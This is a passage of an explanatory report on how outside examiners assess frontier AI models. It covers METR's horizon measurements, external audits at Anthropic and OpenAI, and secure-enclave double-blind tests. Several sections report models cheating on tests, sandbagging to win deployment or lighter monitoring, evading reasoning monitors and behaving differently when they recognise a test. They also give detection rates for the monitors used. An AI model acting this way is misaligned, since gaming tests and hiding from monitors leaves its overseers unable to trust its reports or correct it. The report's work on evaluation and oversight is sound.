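where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.8. Now suppose that a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the examiner discards those attempts and 80% if they count as successes. Solving for *h* gives horizons of about 10, 38 and 91 hours, all from the same ten attempts.

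METR fits the curve to many tasks, but only 5 of its 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A few doubtful runs can therefore have a large effect. Cheating can matter even at lower rates. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, about 4%, and counting those as failures lowered the horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

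When a model cheats, the examiner doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that it never could have, and counting them all as successes assumes that it always could have, so the estimate for honest ability should lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270. Discarding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheated because it was stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

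METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and they don't settle how Sol ranks against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, since a jump would depart from the trend. It would be better to repair the tasks and repeat the runs with clearer instructions, because METR believes that wording affects how often models cheat. The problem has persisted since June. *AI R&D-relevant model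 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Sandbagging

A model may also fail on purpose. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, or that the model could choose to do so itself, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

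It is a warning sign when a new model scores below a weaker predecessor on one subject while improving on related ones. This was one reason thezvi was suspicious of GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. A small drop can also be due to chance or a side effect of other training, so it is a reason to investigate further but proves nothing alone.

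The usual next step is to read the model's written reasoning. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 81 transcripts, 31 from tasks that measure research ability and 50 from staged scenarios about misconduct. People read 30 of the misconduct transcripts, and an automated monitor checked the other 51 transcripts for signs of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In earlier trials it had detected 79% of artificial examples.

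With no confirmed cases in the 31 ability transcripts, the rate of sandbagging that the monitor could detect is roughly below 9% at 95% confidence, or 12% after dividing by 0.79 to allow for missed cases. So even if real sandbagging looks like the artificial examples, it could have occurred in up to about one run in eight. METR called its evidence weak. It relied more on the results matching other benchmarks and expectations from earlier models, and on its view that the model was too unreliable to deceive examiners in a sophisticated way without leaving traces.

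Both the transcripts and that last argument are less reassuring for newer models. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. METR also took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour, because it showed that OpenAI could detect and report it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. An examiner who finds no sign of misbehaviour in the transcripts therefore needs some other reason to believe that the model did not misbehave.

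### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may sandbag, but it may also behave as it otherwise would, try harder, or misunderstand what the examiner wants.

Awareness of being tested has clearly become more common. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The Apollo and Anthropic figures come from different measures, so they don't form a single trend.

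Anthropic's 43% figure covers awareness of being tested that the model may never have put into words. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's choices changed. The omission is serious because a reader who knows only that awareness affected 43% of transcripts can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

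An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen shows that models can behave worse in a test than in real use. It compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real Codex use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and in only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

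The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong absolute rates.

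This study was about conduct, but the same kind of mistake could affect a test of capability. If a model believes a hacking exercise is a test of restraint, it may decline to attack, and the examiner may record the refusal as a lack of ability.

The examiner can check for this by changing what the model believes about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to use a forbidden shortcut and added one sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took only a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. But the design takes little work and is easy to adapt. An examiner could run a capability test with and without such a sentence,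 and again with a clear request for full effort. If the score stays the same, awareness of being tested probably matters little, unless the model recognised the test every time.

Comparison with real use, as in the OpenAI study, is more convincing but seldom possible for dangerous capabilities, because ordinary use should include no cases of, for example, a model attacking power stations. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

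### What written assurances can settle

Some of these doubts concern facts that the developer knows and an examiner can't see. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The public can't read the checklist because METR removed its details and exact wording from the published report, according to Lucas Sato of METR.

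METR did publish a summary of the assurances it received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. The main ones were:

| OpenAI's assurance | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Sandbagging by the developer |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Whether transcripts are informative |
| It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | Too little elicitation |
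| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Errors that only the developer could see |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute | An unnoticed jump in ability |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Tampering with the evidence |

The assurances are most useful where OpenAI describes its own actions. It knows whether it trained a model to do badly on certain tests, and a written denial is harder to explain away later than silence. The assurances are less useful as evidence of what the model can do, because a company that never looked for a better scaffold can truthfully say that it knows of none.

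METR did not independently verify the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A regulator who relies on the conclusion is therefore partly relying on OpenAI's word, and should ask what would happen to the company if the statements were false. Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI goes a little further. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says that Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Wider access also reduces the need for assurances. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that such access let METR state a limit on risk without the caveats of earlier projects.

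### Whether behavioural tests can ever be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better behavioural tests won't solve the problem. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and has limited catastrophic capabilities. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during testing. A model that conceals an objective throughout the test leaves the same record as one without that objective. If the concealment is perfect, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the examiner should not change her estimate, however many tests she runs.

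Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate for establishing narrow limits on capability. Their criticism of such testing is strongest for hidden objectives, since no prompt can force a model to reveal one. It is weaker for capabilities, because better tools and further training can sometimes bring out an ability that a model did not show at first. Their main thesis includes "bounded catastrophic capability", but they narrow the claim to hidden objectives, deception and early signs of loss of control when they reply to critics.

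The critics argue that several kinds of evidence together can justify a decision even if none is conclusive. Safety cases in aviation and medicine work this way. OpenAI similarly argues that fixed tests, observation during training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour provide stronger evidence together than any one does alone. Anthropic also plans to keep parallel lines of argument, according to Business Standard.

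Running several checks helps more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an examiner thinks it 20% likely that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. She runs three checks, each of which would miss such an ability half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the checks fail independently, three clean results lower her estimate to 3%. If all three miss the ability when the model recognises a test and find it otherwise, they amount to one check, and her estimate falls only to 11%. Three behavioural tests in similar environments are probably closer to the second case. Further training, a developer's records and a measurement of the model's internal activity are more likely to fail for separate reasons.

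Seth and Sankarapu reply that aircraft and medical devices have well-understood ways of failing, within limits set by physics or chemistry, and that frontier AI does not. That is a good reason to demand more evidence, but converging evidence still has value. When people can demonstrate a capability and train for it, several different kinds of checks can together reasonably support a claim that a model lacks it. Their argument still largely holds for hidden objectives and for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

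They want examiners to add evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from the numbers inside the model. They cite a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. When deception is rare, most flags would still be false alarms. If one response in a thousand is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of those, only about 9% of its flags will be correct. The probe also learns from known examples of deception, and a real case may not resemble them.

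Another method, sparse autoencoders, is meant to separate a model's internal activity into features that each have one meaning. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which it did worse than linear probes, and one in which it did no better than a random baseline. They recognise that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring the right thing, so they propose combining it with two other checks. Examiners would alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training.

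When a model fails a capability test, interpretability today is mainly useful for showing that the model may have recognised the test or answered deceptively, as in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. It can't yet show that the model lacks the ability. Seth and Sankarapu think that outside verifiers could already run probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks isn't feasible for models above about 400 billion. They say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, trials showed that these checks were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

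## Letting outside examiners into the company

METR accepted OpenAI's written assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without verifying them. An examiner working inside a company can check some of these statements by reading the training records, questioning the people who did the work and testing models that customers will never receive. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outsiders do more of this. What the public learns depends on what the company lets examiners see and publish.

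### What each kind of access can settle

The January 2026 paper *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time, and defines three access levels. At AL1, examiners can only send prompts and read answers (black-box access), and they get minimal information. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activity. AL2 lies in between.

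These levels are designed for tests of dangerous capabilities. Many claims about an unreleased model also concern what the company did, so a regulator needs to consider access to documents and staff separately.

| Access | What an examiner can do | Claims it can help settle | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Give the model tasks and score its answers | The model can do a stated task | Whether a failure is due to safeguards, poor elicitation or sandbagging |
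| Model internals | Remove safeguards, train the model further, study its internal activity | The model still fails without the usual obstacles | Abilities that nobody knows how to bring out |
| Documents and data | Read training records, internal scores and logs | What the company did, and whether its public statements match its private ones | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Staff | Ask how people did the work and what the records leave out | How much of a success was the model's own | Honest mistakes, and matters that employees are afraid to discuss |

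More access to the model does not make up for missing documents. For example, a regulator who wants to know how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work could query the model for months without finding out. She would learn more by reading the records of Alpöge's sessions with the model and interviewing him for an hour.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) rates the whole audit, not just the access. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 belong near the bottom of that scale. The longer arrangements of 2026 are more ambitious, but none is close to AAL-4, because the companies agreed the scope in advance and could withhold material.

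### Who chooses, who pays and how long it takes

So far, companies have usually chosen their own examiners. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could choose one instead. The trust may request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but it had not done so when thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to use that power next time.

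Payment from the company under review is the most familiar threat to an examiner's independence. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Its money comes from donations, and its *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore offend a developer without losing funding, but it still needs the developer's permission to come back. Any examiner that depends on invitations has some reason to soften its criticism, and only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would remove that reason.

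How much time an examiner needs depends on the claim being checked. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks and with a similar result. Three weeks were enough to show that vulnerabilities existed. If the examiners had found none, it would have been much harder to tell whether the systems were sound or the visit was too short.

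Developers also have a legitimate reason for caution, since every examiner gives thieves another possible way to reach their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible computers. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several rival developers is an attractive target, and it has more to protect as its access improves.

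The company may also want to control what the examiner publishes. Such control hardly limited what readers learned from METR's pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though METR's next large project at Anthropic ended very differently. In the pilot, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could still state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

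### An objection in May

That project grew out of a question about how much AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors in Anthropic's own research. The answer matters for any forecast of what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do. If AI help makes each generation arrive sooner, forecasters who extend the old trend will give their warnings too late.

Anthropic addressed the question in its February 2026 risk report, but in May METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. Much of the case rested on a survey of how 16 employees used the models, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

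Answers from 16 people establish little. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, the formula for a run of failures shows that up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The more serious problem is that people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because a thousand employees can all make the same mistake.

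METR also found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Researchers who use AI for most of their coding and analysis may progress much faster while still making all the important decisions themselves, so evidence that the models can't replace a researcher does not show that research hasn't sped up.

METR could make that criticism from the logic of the public report, but it needed non-public evidence to judge the rest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's case relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and that METR had seen some of this material through other collaborations. Someone with only the published report would have had to rely on Anthropic's summary of that material.

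### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR returned to the question with much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the study on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

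thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it received. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them. It also provided its training compute in many areas and historical data on how efficiently it used compute and data in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Further records covered staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much each team thought AI helped. METR held about 15 interviews on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

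Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on METR's work. METR believes nobody at the company knows more about measuring this acceleration. An outsider could easily misread an internal chart without such help, but the help also gives the company some influence over how the outsider reads it. METR evidently needed the help, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed repeatedly as it received more detailed information.

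### How METR arrived at a doubling

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew in two periods:

acceleration = index points per year after October 2025 / index points per year before October 2025.

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

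The estimate depends on how the analyst handles the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The range is a reason not to treat 1.5 as a firm lower limit, since the 95% interval accounts for random error but not for the choice of method.

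Some of the most important data came from unreleased models. Anthropic let METR see scores for three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

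A change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models are more useful for judging whether Claude Mythos was a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it was. With three later models in the data, that argument is much harder to sustain. Outsiders who could test only released models could not have settled the question, however good their tests were.

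METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

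The staff polls gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack votes, employees who used the strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Its own survey of 349 technical workers, also listed on the *Featured Research* page, found a median self-reported gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR has doubts about that figure too.

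Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the time needed to improve a model is work that AI makes *s* times as fast, and the rest is unchanged, such as waiting for training runs. The overall speed-up is then

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

With *s* = 12 and *f* = 0.55, this comes to 2.0. A hundredfold gain on the same work would raise it only to 2.2, because the other 45% of the time would remain. The fraction is invented, and the real one may change as AI takes over more tasks, but the example shows why the polls can't be converted into a rate of progress for the company.

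METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. This range is wider than AECI's interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could push the pace higher than METR estimates. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, although most of those on the project accepted the doubling.

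According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before they saw the data. This makes the conclusion more credible, because they were less likely to be looking for evidence to confirm a belief they already held. "About twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI" is a reasonable reading of what is public, but the estimate is not precise enough to base plans on the difference between 1.7 and 2. Whether this pace crosses a threshold in Anthropic's policy is a separate question.

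### The public and private versions of one report

METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could compare it with the company's public statement that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

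No test of a model could have revealed this. The public sentence is defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably imagine a figure well below 2 and would not guess that the company thought the figure might already be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

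In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but disagreed about how fast progress was.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, the analysis of possible bottlenecks is largely missing. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this, and readers can't examine its reasoning.

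According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish gave a fuller defence in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive.

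The safety argument for the redactions is serious, because describing which research methods worked would help every competitor. But the same redactions also make commercial sense, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a doubtful case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Brinsa complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with these, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

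thezvi also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published one. METR's own description is more cautious. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Readers should therefore not assume that the missing pages would remove their doubts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

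A second examiner could reduce that reliance without publishing anything. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has accelerated substantially, and expects METR to reach the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not it has. If METR finds that progress has accelerated, that finding has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises her estimate to 79%. If another examiner, equally reliable and making mistakes independently, read the full report and the data and agreed, her estimate would rise to 97%. In practice, both examiners would depend on records that Anthropic selected, so the gain would be smaller. But the second examiner would need only the same confidentiality terms as the first, and rival developers would learn nothing.

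McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. The loss curves and index scores the company released in December let outsiders see part of what METR saw, that the internal models are stronger than the released ones, but the data do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

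### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. OpenAI took its first step on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations, which it also presented as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi sets out the terms. McCandlish says that METR's study is separate from Anthropic's pledge and began well before it.

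| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
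| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the project, assessors may get access to saved copies of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. This goes well beyond querying a model, and in places reaches the highest access level. But the access is mostly used to answer questions about conduct, so a regulator who wants to know whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen will learn little from these four projects, even if they all go well.

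Apollo's work has the clearest structure, because it starts from four claims that OpenAI's records and models could contradict:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

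Only the second is an ordinary test result. Apollo can examine the first through training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and the third through logs of internal use. The fourth is partly a capability claim, because it implies that the models cannot hide such reasoning from the monitors.

The fourth claim matters a lot because clean logs, like failed tests, are reassuring only if the monitoring would probably have detected an attempt. Apollo should test detection first, perhaps by planting artificial cases, to learn how much evidence a clean log provides.

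Apollo's redaction terms look better for readers than METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Still, a company can usually find a confidentiality reason for hiding an awkward fact, so the protection depends on Apollo's willingness to dispute such reasons. Apollo also has far more time to find the independent proof it needs if OpenAI won't confirm what employees say. If its six people work full time for the four months, they will have roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with fewer than 30 for METR at Anthropic.

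### The dispute over employee-level access

thezvi welcomes the four choices but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short pilots, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

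METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can narrow an examiner's scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is less expansive. A second, broader METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover. If METR reports that it found no serious misbehaviour in the chosen training run, that finding will cover only the run OpenAI agreed to, not the wider survey METR proposed. METR's freedom to set priorities within the run is a real safeguard, but it does not extend to other models.

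OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could do more good as an independent company. thezvi takes that as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but says its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's training safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But a regulator should count its work more as help for OpenAI's engineers than as a check on OpenAI's claims.

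The harshest critics are three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Because the three are in a dispute with OpenAI, their account needs the same caution as the company's. But the evidence for the missing Slack access and METR's narrow scope does not depend on their word.

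thezvi reports that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not they were justified, he expects them to make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders. This could weaken interviews even where the written terms allow them. An examiner can read a log without anyone's cooperation, but she may never learn that a second log exists unless an employee feels safe enough to mention it. Agreements of this kind should therefore protect employees who answer an examiner's questions, and should let the examiner choose whom to ask.

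## Proving facts about a hidden model with cryptography and secure hardware

Testing a model can cause leaks, as can letting examiners into a company. Developers don't want to hand over their weights because a thief might copy them, and examiners don't want to hand over their questions because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence from Xu and colleagues (2024) that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

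Three methods let one party prove a fact while keeping some or all of the underlying material secret. Each relies on commitments, which are published hashes that tie that party to a specific file without revealing its contents.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the examiner must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The sealed model, the sealed questions and code that both sides have approved | A signed score, tied to hashes of the model, test and code | The chip makers, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
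| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights, a public model design and questions that the developer can read | Answers, with a proof that the committed weights produced them | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Re-running training | Saved copies of the model, with the training data and code | A match or mismatch for each sampled segment | Whoever runs the checking computers |

### Secure enclaves

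A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that authenticates the key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the result with that key. This signed statement, called an attestation, shows outsiders which program is running.

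The hash only identifies the program. To learn what the program does, an examiner needs its source code and must confirm that building that code gives the same hash. The examiner also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

Trask and colleagues describe a test of this kind as follows:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
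2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the examiner uploads its questions and scoring code. Both use encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
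5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed on.

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own secret prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software managed the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the examiners could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The technical report shows that the method works but does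 not give the model's scores.

People's time is a bigger burden than computing power. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, although that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute AISI, which used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of data. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, of which the computers needed 71 seconds. With real secrets, lawyers and security staff also have to agree, which takes far longer.

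Model size is a more serious limit. Google hasn't said how large its model is, but the pilot used a single graphics chip (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were in that memory at two bytes each, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters. Trask and colleagues say frontier models have grown beyond trillions of parameters, so testing one would take many linked chips. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model.

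The pilot also fell short of its own design. Google's code for running the model used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. Outsiders can't exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestations.

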